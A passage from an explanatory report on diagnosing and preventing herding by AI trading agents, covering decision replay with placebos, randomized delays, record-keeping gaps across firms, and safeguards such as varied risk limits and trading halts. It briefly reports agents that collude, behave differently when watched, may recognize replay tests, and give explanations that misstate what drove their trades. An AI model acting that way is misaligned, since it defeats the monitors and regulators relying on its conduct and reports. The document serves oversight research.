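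A rerun must supply the original data instead of letting the agent fetch current prices, and it must restore everything else that affected the run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test system in which tools sometimes failed at random. They restored five copies of each state, and the five always agreed with each other. But the copies departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the computer's position in its sequence of random numbers. When that was restored too, every copy matched the original.

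So the monitor has to compare reruns with what actually happened, as well as with each other. The test used a fixed script with no language model, so it doesn't show how much such a mismatch would change an AI agent's decisions.

### Removing the other agents

The monitor can now remove the other agents' purchases from the input, along with their effect on price and volume, and run the decision again. It also needs a baseline for comparison, because some decisions would have changed even without the edit.

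Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use such a baseline to test whether models can find the decisive mistake in another agent's failed task. They restore the state just before a chosen step, replace the agent's action and run the agent from there five times. They also run it five times with its original action, which they call a placebo, and count only the difference between the two success rates. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) similarly resamples one step and measures how far the outcomes shift. It also divides credit among steps whose effects overlap.

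The same subtraction works for purchases. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 active agents buy during the burst. The monitor reruns all 10,000 decisions twice, once with the original inputs and once with the price feed frozen. With the feed frozen, 800 purchases remain in one hypothetical case and only 100 in another.

| | Mostly other causes | Mostly feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases in the burst | 1,000 | 1,000 |
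| Purchases when rerun with the original inputs | 950 | 950 |
| Purchases when rerun with a frozen price feed | 800 | 100 |
| Purchases that depend on the price rise | 150 | 850 |
| Share of the rerun total | 16% | 89% |

Without the placebo, the monitor would have attributed 200 purchases to feedback in the first case instead of 150. If each agent has about a one in ten chance of buying, the total typically varies by about 30 from one rerun to the next, so a gap of 150 is unlikely to be due to chance.

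The monitor has to rerun all 10,000 agents, not just the 1,000 that bought. Suppose each agent has a one in ten chance of buying regardless of the price, so feedback has no effect. Rerunning all the agents would again produce about 1,000 purchases, but only about 100 would come from the original buyers. A monitor who froze the feed and reran only those buyers would therefore see about 100 purchases and wrongly conclude that feedback had caused nine tenths of the burst.

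In the first case, 800 purchases still need an explanation. Suppose the monitor keeps the feed frozen and removes a headline that all the agents had read, and purchases fall to 60, so 740 of the 800 required the headline. The monitor then restores the headline and randomly assigns the agents to models from five developers, and 300 buy. The shared model therefore led to 500 more purchases than the mixture of models. The 740 and the 500 can't be added, because many purchases required both the headline and the shared model's response to it.

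In the second case, 100 purchases would have happened at the old price, and the price rise increased the total to 950. The monitor still has to use the same two steps to find out what caused those 100.

### Delaying what some agents see

An exchange or a broker could use a random delay, which, unlike replay, doesn't require access to the model. Suppose it shows recent trades and prices one minute late to half of the agents, chosen at random, while news reaches everyone on time. If 200 agents in each half buy during the first minute, they are probably not reacting to each other. If 200 buy in the half with current prices and only 40 in the delayed half, most of the early buying depends on what the agents see in the market. Because the delay is random, any hidden news or shared habit affects both halves about equally, so the delay provides the outside variation needed to address Manski's problem.

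Comparing the delayed half of the agents with the other half understates feedback that spreads across the whole market. The delayed agents buy less, so the others see less buying and react less. Delaying every agent in some markets and none in others would avoid this, but each market would count as only one observation, however many agents it contains. Delays also make customers trade on old prices, so they have to be short or limited to simulated accounts.

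Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, show why a large group of agents may amount to a single observation. They created groups of eight copies of one model and gave each copy a private briefing. In some groups, the agents then talked in pairs for 30 rounds, while in others they didn't talk. Every agent took a short personality questionnaire before and after. In each of two scenarios, the change in scores, summed over five traits, was about 0.9 points larger in the groups that talked. The agents in a group had influenced each other, so Zheng and colleagues treat each group as one observation.

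Their study also shows that an isolation test can easily exaggerate that influence. In another condition, agents wrote roughly as much text as the talking agents but never saw anyone else's. Their scores moved by about 0.7 points more than those of agents that did nothing. Having partners added only about 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant. Most of the apparent influence may therefore have come from the agents' own writing, though the split is uncertain because each condition had only five to eight groups.

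Isolated agents should therefore do the same amount of work as the others. *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026) uses this kind of comparison, with agents pursuing their own tasks either alone or with access to a shared message board. In a market, the monitor would also have to hide prices and volume from the isolated agents.

### Slow effects and agents that notice the test

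Replaying one decision can miss feedback that builds up over many steps. Suppose an agent buys at 10:00 because the price is rising, and writes in its memory that the token is a good investment. At 10:05 it buys more. If the monitor replays only the 10:05 decision with the price frozen, the note is still in memory and the agent will probably buy again. The monitor would then count that purchase as independent of the other agents, although their earlier purchases led to the note.

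Pakhomov and Nijkamp make the general point that changing only what an agent sees, with everything else fixed, measures a direct effect. To measure the total effect, the monitor has to restart from before the first influence. For a market, that means simulating every agent and the price from before the burst, so the result depends on the price impact built into the simulation. The monitor also needs many runs, because the same market can turn out differently each time, as Saxena and colleagues' mixed markets did. Replaying a trained agent cannot show what happened during its training, which is when Anand and colleagues' investors learned from each other's withdrawals.

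Agents may also behave differently when they are watched, so behaviour recorded under close supervision may be a poor guide to behaviour without it. *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a November 2026 survey of research on language-model trading agents, cites an auction experiment in which regulatory oversight made agents collude less and pressure from an authority figure made them collude more.

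An agent might also recognize a replay. If an edit makes trading volume rise sharply while the price doesn't move, the data look wrong, and a capable model may stop treating the decision as real. The monitor can reduce this risk by editing price, volume and recent trades consistently. Comparing unedited replays with the original decisions would show whether agents behave differently in replays generally, but not whether the edits revealed the test.

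### What researchers record today

The survey lists ten signals a reviewer needs to check a trading agent. They appear below from most to least commonly recorded, along with how each would help explain a burst.

| Signal | What it can show about a burst |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and confidence | Which cause the agent gives for its own action |
| Time-stamped inputs | Whether the agent could have seen earlier purchases or the news |
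| Model version and configuration | Whether the buyers shared a model or had just received an update |
| Messages between agents | Whether agents influenced each other directly |
| Evaluation over time | Whether behaviour changed as results came in |
| State and memory | Whether an earlier event was still affecting decisions |
| Order linked to intent | Whether an order belonged to an earlier plan |
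| Human intervention | Whether a person approved or changed the order |
| External records | Whether the trades took place as the agent reported |
| Identical-input replay | How often the decision changes by itself |

The survey requires five records to reconstruct a single decision: time-stamped inputs, reasoning, the link from order to intent, the model version and configuration, and any human intervention. No study it reviewed records more than three of them. One person judged what each study recorded, often from a summary, so the exact counts are provisional. The gap is larger for a monitor of many agents, who also needs to be able to replay decisions with identical inputs and to have matching records for the agents that did not buy.

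Models' explanations of their trades are the most commonly recorded signal, but they are among the least reliable. Barton and colleagues describe a test that rebuilt real trading situations and swapped the tokens' names. Models chose tokens named after animals more often, even when their explanations cited market data. A monitor who relied on those explanations would have mistaken this common cause for many separate judgments about the market.

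Finding the source of a failure is difficult even in small teams of agents. The survey reports that on Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, the best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the decisive step in only 14.2%. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest step that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. Someone reading the log can only guess whether a correction would have had that effect.

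The Who&When figures date from 2025, and newer models do better when they have complete records. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) planted faults in simulated workflows and asked five models to find them. With full records, the models found the step where the fault began in 34 to 97% of cases. With only the fields that common logging standards cover, they could still tell almost perfectly that something had gone wrong, but they found the step at most 0.5% of the time. When the records lacked only the content of the agents' decisions, no model found the step in any case.

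Zhu and Pu also built pairs of runs with different faults but identical visible records, so the only justified answer was that the cause is unknown. Two of the five models named a cause every time, even when they were told to check whether the evidence was sufficient. A monitor who asks a model to explain a burst from incomplete logs may therefore get a confident answer that the logs don't support.

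Replay allows a stricter test because the proposed correction has to work when the task is rerun. In Canale and Soulis's benchmark, corrections from the best of 13 models raised the success rate on failed tasks by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo.

### Who holds which records

| Party | What it can see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Firm that deploys the agents | Its own agents' instructions, inputs, memory, orders and human approvals | Other firms' agents, and changes inside a model that a provider hosts |
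| Model provider | Its model versions, and requests from many customers if its privacy terms allow | Which requests led to trades, and agents that run on other models |
| Exchange | Every order, cancellation and trade on its own market | Why an agent placed an order, which model it used, and what it saw elsewhere |
| Supervisor | Orders from many firms, and any records it can require them to hand over | Instructions and memory that nobody kept |

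Existing record-keeping rules cover orders much better than the decisions behind them. According to the survey, official order records show what an agent ordered but not why. US brokers must store their electronic records so that any change leaves a trace. The EU's AI Act requires operators of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, but algorithmic trading is not on its list of high-risk uses. Neither rule makes clear whether an agent's instructions, retrieved documents and memory count as records that a firm must keep. Providers can also update a hosted model without notice, and a firm that didn't log the version may be unable to reproduce last month's decisions.

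The largest gap is coordination across firms, which none of the studies in the survey records in a live market. If the 1,000 purchases came from 40 firms, 25 from each, no firm would see anything unusual in its own records. A model provider might notice hundreds of similar requests but wouldn't know which ones led to trades. The exchange would see the whole burst without knowing that most of the buyers used one model.

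One remedy would be to tag each order with the model version and a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the agent's instructions and of each news item it read. A supervisor could then count how many orders in a burst came from agents that used the same model or read the same headline, without seeing anyone's strategy. The supervisor would also need a baseline, such as the share of active agents using each model. It would be remarkable for one model to produce 700 of the 1,000 orders if 20% of active agents used it, but not if 70% did.

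Fingerprints can show that two inputs were identical, but nobody can rerun a decision from them, so firms would still have to keep the originals. The supervisor could then ask all 40 firms to repeat their agents' decisions with the price rise removed, and add up the results. Every firm would need the same edited price feed, which the exchange is best placed to produce because it has the record of all the trades.

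## Which warning signs and safeguards work for which cause

A monitor who has worked out why many agents sold at once still has to choose a safeguard. An obvious one is to make the agents more diverse, so that they don't all make the same mistake. Simulations give conflicting results on whether this works, largely because agents can be alike in several ways.

### The case for diversity

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned in *Agents of change* (2026) that AI agents could make a stressed market more volatile if they respond alike to the same prompts or triggers. The Bank is working on simulations with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding.

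In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told lawmakers that the Bank saw no risk to the whole financial system from AI in markets at that time, Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. But by November 2026 Hall was warning that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity, Jakubowski reported in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026).

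In its own assessment that month, the committee noted that harm could arise even if every agent works as intended, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The committee still considers the use of agents in critical financial functions limited. In a survey of UK financial firms published in October, 22% had systems with conditional autonomy, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy.

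If identical reactions are the danger, a natural remedy, though not one Breeden proposed, is for firms to use different models, so that errors specific to one model partly cancel out. This remedy rests on the assumption that agents sell together because their models respond alike.

### A simulation in which more providers made no difference

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, tested that assumption in a simulated market of 20 shares, where AI agents manage people's savings. The shares' underlying returns come from 33 years of US data. The agents follow fixed rules and use no language model, but Kohli matched the similarity of their opinions to what Ross and colleagues measured in real models. In the standard version, the agents hold 5% of the market.

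Each agent predicts which shares will do well and chooses a portfolio. An automatic risk check then runs every day. For half of the agents, it sells shares when the portfolio's recent volatility exceeds a target. For 30%, it halves the client's holdings after their value falls more than 15% from its peak.

The agents' opinions are far from independent. In a very large population, the effective number of independent agents is

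1/[(1 − h)(ρ + (1 − ρ)H)]

where h is the share of the variation in opinions that is specific to each client, ρ is the share of the rest that all models have in common, and H is the chance that two randomly chosen agents use the same provider. Kohli uses 0.4 for h, 0.48 for ρ and 0.66 for H, the last from data on consumer chatbots. The formula then gives 2.0. Even if no two agents used the same provider, it would give only 3.5.

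Yet concentration did not make market-wide falls worse. Kohli's main measure, which we can call tail liquidation, is a size of fall in the share index. Agents' own trading causes a larger fall in only 1% of five-day periods. This measure rose with agents' share of the market, from 0.62% at a 1% share to 1.41% at 5% and 2.16% at 15%. Replacing the dominant provider with ten equal ones changed tail liquidation by 0.2% of its value, with a margin of error of 5%.

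Agents' opinions about companies mostly move money from one share to another. Suppose 1,000 agents come to prefer company A to company B, and each sells $100 of B to buy $100 of A. A's price rises and B's falls, but the market barely moves. If a risk check makes the same agents sell $100 of each, the whole market falls. In Kohli's simulation, market-wide selling comes mainly from these risk checks, which respond to the same volatility on the same day.

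Speed also affects tail liquidation. Kohli compared the agents with a traditional automated adviser that had the same opinions but reviewed each client only once a month, on staggered dates. The agents' tail liquidation was 1.47 to 1.90 times as large as the traditional adviser's.

These results depend on keeping opinions and risk rules separate, which real agents may not do. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, examined the code of seven published trading systems and found no loss limit or position limit outside the language model in any of them. If the model also decides when to cut risk, moving some agents to another provider would vary their risk rules too, and could help more than it did in Kohli's simulation.

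### When more providers do help

Kohli also gave agents a false, pessimistic view of the market for five days. In some runs only one provider's agents received it, and in others all agents did. The table shows the largest resulting fall in the index.

| Who receives the false view | One provider has 80% of agents | Ten equal providers |
|---|---|---|
| Agents on the largest provider | 1.05% | 0.19% |
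| All agents | 1.22% | 1.28% |

Diversity is therefore a good defence against a fault in one provider's model, but having more providers makes it more likely that at least one will fail. If each of ten providers had a 1% chance of failing in a given year, the chance of at least one failure would be almost 10%. The market would have small falls more often instead of a rare large one.

Using models from more providers does not protect a market against a false story that every model acts on. Wang and Saxena gave the same false headline to models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google, and all three sold their entire holding. In a simulated market with 400 agents that made the same decision, the headline caused a crash in every run. Each agent sold everything in a single order, and all the orders arrived within one round of decisions. A mixture of the three models would presumably have crashed the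 market too.

For this kind of common cause, checking the story makes more sense than changing the models. An agent could confirm where a report came from and look for a second source before trading. None of the 15 published designs that Wang and Saxena reviewed describes doing both. The second source has to be independent, because two news sites that copy the same press release provide only one piece of evidence.

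Wang and Saxena also simulated feedback without any false news. In that simulation, 400 agents whose model sells when prices fall deepened a flash crash from 9.2% to 17.3%, as a feedback loop with a gain of about 0.47 would. The effect depends on how much each agent holds compared with normal trading in the share, so 400 agents is not a general danger level.

### When similarity lowers losses

In a third simulation, making traders more alike sometimes reduced their losses. *Homogeneous AI Traders, Endogenous Liquidity, and Phase Reversals in Tail Risk*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, simulates traders that learn from their profits and losses and have limits that make them cut their holdings when volatility rises.

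Greater similarity among traders almost always made their positions more crowded, but it could either raise or lower the average loss in the worst 1% of cases. It lowered that loss when trades moved prices strongly and traders learned quickly. Volatility then rose sharply for all of them at once, so they cut their holdings together and had less to lose.

The effect also depended on what the traders shared. Shared signals mainly produced long periods of stress, and shared learning rules made such periods start more often. A shared risk model had relatively little effect by itself.

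That last result doesn't necessarily contradict Kohli, who sees synchronized risk rules as the main problem, because the two simulations measure different harms. One measures what traders lose, while Kohli's measures how far agents' selling lowers prices. If a hundred funds all sell at the start of a fall, they may escape the later losses and still make the fall worse for everyone else.

Kohli's replays of past crises show that early selling can make a market fall deeper or shallower. With agents holding 10% of the market, the 2020 fall was 8.6 percentage points deeper. The slower 2008 fall was 1.5 points shallower, because agents sold early and had started buying back before the market reached its lowest point.

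### What a monitor can watch

Ordinary volatility gives almost no warning. In Kohli's simulation, annual volatility was 19.5% without agents and 19.7% when agents held 15% of the market, because their effect was concentrated in a few bad weeks.

Kohli therefore built a fragility index from the total trading of all agents:

index = Yσ√q/(1 − κ)

Here σ is the market's daily volatility, and q is the typical daily swing in agents' net trading, as a fraction of market volume. Y measures price impact, and κ is the estimated gain of the feedback loop between agents' trades and prices. If Y is 1, σ is 1.2%, q is 4% and there is no feedback, the index is 0.24%. If q rises to 16%, the index doubles.

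Kohli tested the index on 240 simulated markets with widely varying settings. He calculated the index from the first half of each market's history and used it to predict tail liquidation in the second half. In the 80 markets that Kohli had not used to fit the prediction, the index explained 56% of the variation in tail liquidation (on a logarithmic scale). The agents' share of the market explained 23%, and concentration among providers explained none of it. The predictions were off by an average of 0.39 percentage points, which is large compared with a median tail liquidation of 0.87%.

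The index gives little help in identifying the cause of a possible sell-off. It was equally accurate without κ, because feedback was weak in most of these markets. It mainly measures how much agents trade in the same direction and how easily their trades move prices. A high value could reflect shared risk rules or a shared news feed, so a monitor would still need replays or records of which model placed each order.

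The test also favours the index, because the simulated markets effectively follow the square-root rule for price impact that Kohli used to derive it. Kohli accepts that anyone using the index would have to recalibrate it on real data on agents' trading, which does not yet exist at scale.

Collecting that data need not reveal anyone's trades. Each firm could add up its clients' trades, and a secure system could combine the totals and add random noise. In Kohli's simulation, a trading limit based on the noisy total worked as well as one based on the exact total when the total covered ten million clients. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the noise triggered the limit on an extra 23% of days.

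### Changing the risk rules

Kohli compared several safeguards in the same simulated markets. All the changes below are relative to the standard version.

| Safeguard | Change in tail liquidation |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | No clear change |
| More personal advice | +6% |
| Strong random noise in each agent's opinions | +12% |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% |
| Cap on agents' trading | −35% |
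| Varied risk limits | −52% |
| Spread trades, cap and varied limits together | −63% |

Varied risk limits keep agents from all selling on the same day. Suppose 1,000 agents all cut their holdings when volatility passes 20%. If volatility rises from 18% to 21%, all of them sell. If their limits are instead spread evenly between 15% and 25%, only about 300 sell during that rise, and another 300 have already sold.

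When agents' trading exceeds 20% of a normal day's volume, the cap, which Kohli calls a participation breaker, limits it to 10%. The cap was active on 14.6% of days when used alone but on only 0.7% when combined with the other two measures, and the combination had no measurable cost for clients.

The best measure depends on the risk rule. When every agent had a volatility target, varied limits reduced tail liquidation by 65%, and five-day trading reduced it by 19%. When every agent cut its holdings after losses, five-day trading reduced tail liquidation by 34%, while varied limits made no clear difference. Kohli explains that slower trading can't change the market volatility that triggers sales under a volatility target. Under a loss rule, slower selling causes smaller losses, which trigger fewer further sales. Clients also hold different portfolios, so they reach their loss limits at different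 times even when the limits are the same.

Spreading trades over ten days reduced tail liquidation by 36%, but part of the reduction may come from how Kohli measures it. By Kohli's price-impact formula, an agent that sells in ten equal daily parts eventually lowers the price only about 10% less than one that sells at once, but the largest five-day fall is 33% smaller because only half of the selling fits within five days.

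The combined safeguard uses five-day trading, so this problem affects it much less. It also reduced the largest fall that agents caused in the replayed crises by 62% on average, and that measure has no five-day limit. The main remaining uncertainty comes from the model, which has no professional traders who anticipate the agents' sales. Such traders could either absorb the selling or rush to sell first.

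Breeden also raises the possibility of building public goals into agents' objectives. For example, an agent might have an instruction to sell more slowly in a crisis. That could weaken feedback, but if all agents interpret the instruction the same way, it becomes another common cause.

### Trading halts

Breeden also suggests safeguards similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a crash. The strongest real example in favour of a halt is the five-second pause during the 2010 flash crash, after which buyers returned and prices recovered.

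A trading halt helps only if it starts in time. US exchanges pause trading in a large company's shares after a sharp price move, but in Wang and Saxena's simulation this pause did not start in any of the 300 runs with a false headline. Automatic halts that did not wait for a language model's answer, and hard loss limits outside the model, removed both the crash caused by the headline and the extra fall caused by feedback.

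A loss limit can break a feedback loop if it stops an agent from trading. If it instead makes the agent sell after a loss, it is the kind of rule that caused market-wide selling in Kohli's simulation. Giving every agent the same automatic sell order could cause that selling again.

Halts can also speed up selling before trading stops. Suppose trading will stop for the day once the market is down 7%, and the market is already down 6%. An owner who needs cash today and had planned to sell slowly now has a reason to sell at once, which brings the halt closer. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam described this effect in a theoretical model in 1994.

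China's experience in January 2016 fits the theory. A new rule paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On both 4 and 7 January, the market fell 5%, reopened after the pause and reached the 7% limit within minutes. Regulators then suspended the rule. The case is only suggestive, because investors were also worried about China's economy and currency, and prices might have fallen as far without the rule.

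AI agents could strengthen this effect. Agents that share a model may all reason the same way about an approaching halt and try to sell before it. An agent that plans ahead might sell early because it expects the others to rush.

The effect of a halt also depends on why prices are falling. If feedback is the cause, a halt stops the loop and gives buyers time to arrive. If agents are selling because of a false report, a halt helps only if someone corrects the report before trading resumes. If the bad news is true, a halt gives investors time to understand it but mostly delays the fall.

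### A separate market for people

A more drastic proposal is to keep some markets separate from AI agents. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026), the Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier argues that agents can learn how people think and respond, while people may be unable to understand or predict the agents. He recommends preparing for this with segmented markets that preserve a human fallback, which Blockworks' *AI could make markets unintelligible* describes as a market that works the way markets did at least a decade ago.

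Brunnermeier calls circuit breakers and kill switches "partly an illusion" when people can't understand the agents. These safeguards could fail because agents may respond to them in ways their designers did not expect, such as by selling before a halt. A separate market would not require anyone to predict the agents' behaviour or detect a fault in time.

It would also provide diversity that a mixture of language models does not, because people wouldn't share the agents' training or receive an update at the same moment. But they read much of the same news, so a separate market would protect against a model's error better than against a false story.

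The main difficulty is deciding how separate the markets should be. Suppose a share falls to $60 in the agents' market because of a model error and stays at $95 in the human market. If traders can buy in the agents' market and sell in the human one, their purchases will help the agents' market recover, but their sales will push down the human price. If they can't, the human market is protected, but the same share has two prices while the error lasts.

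The fallback would also need enough regular business to keep traders and standing offers in place, or it would be too thin to use in an emergency. Brunnermeier calls the proposal a speculative first step in preparing for an extreme scenario, and says that AI's benefits for finance probably outweigh its risks. No one has yet shown, in a real market or a simulation, how well it would work.

### What a wrong diagnosis costs

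| Cause | Warning sign | Safeguards that fit | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback through risk rules | Agents sell more after prices fall, even when their other inputs stay the same | Varied limits, slower trading and a cap on agents' trading | Simulation |
| Fault in one provider's model | Most of the unusual orders come from agents on one model | More providers, and a way to switch off the faulty model | Simulation for more providers |
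| False data that all models believe | Agents on different models sell after reading the same report | Checks against an independent source, and a halt until someone corrects the data | Simulation for fast halts, and reasoning for data checks |
| True bad news | Prices also fall in markets with few agents | A short pause, and enough buyers who can wait | The 2010 pause offers indirect support |

A regulator that sees many agents selling together might blame their shared model when the cause is their risk rules. It could then spend years bringing in more model providers and, if Kohli's simulation is right, leave market-wide falls as large as before. Adding random noise to agents' opinions would be worse. At the highest noise level, agents traded more than 11 times the value of their portfolios each year, and clients lost the equivalent of about 2.3% of their savings annually.

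The opposite mistake, blaming risk rules when the real cause is a false story, may do less harm. A regulator who makes it will slow the agents' trading and vary their limits. In Kohli's simulation, those measures still cut the fall from 1.22% to 0.64% when all agents received a false view of the market. A regulator who is unsure of the cause could therefore reasonably start with the risk rules. But the false view lasted only five days. If a shared error lasted for months, slower trading would delay the selling and leave the error in place.

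Slowing agents down is most clearly harmful when they are right. Suppose a company loses a major customer and the value of each share falls from $100 to $80. If a rule makes the agents sell over five days, the price might still be $92 on the second day, and anyone who buys then pays $12 too much per share.
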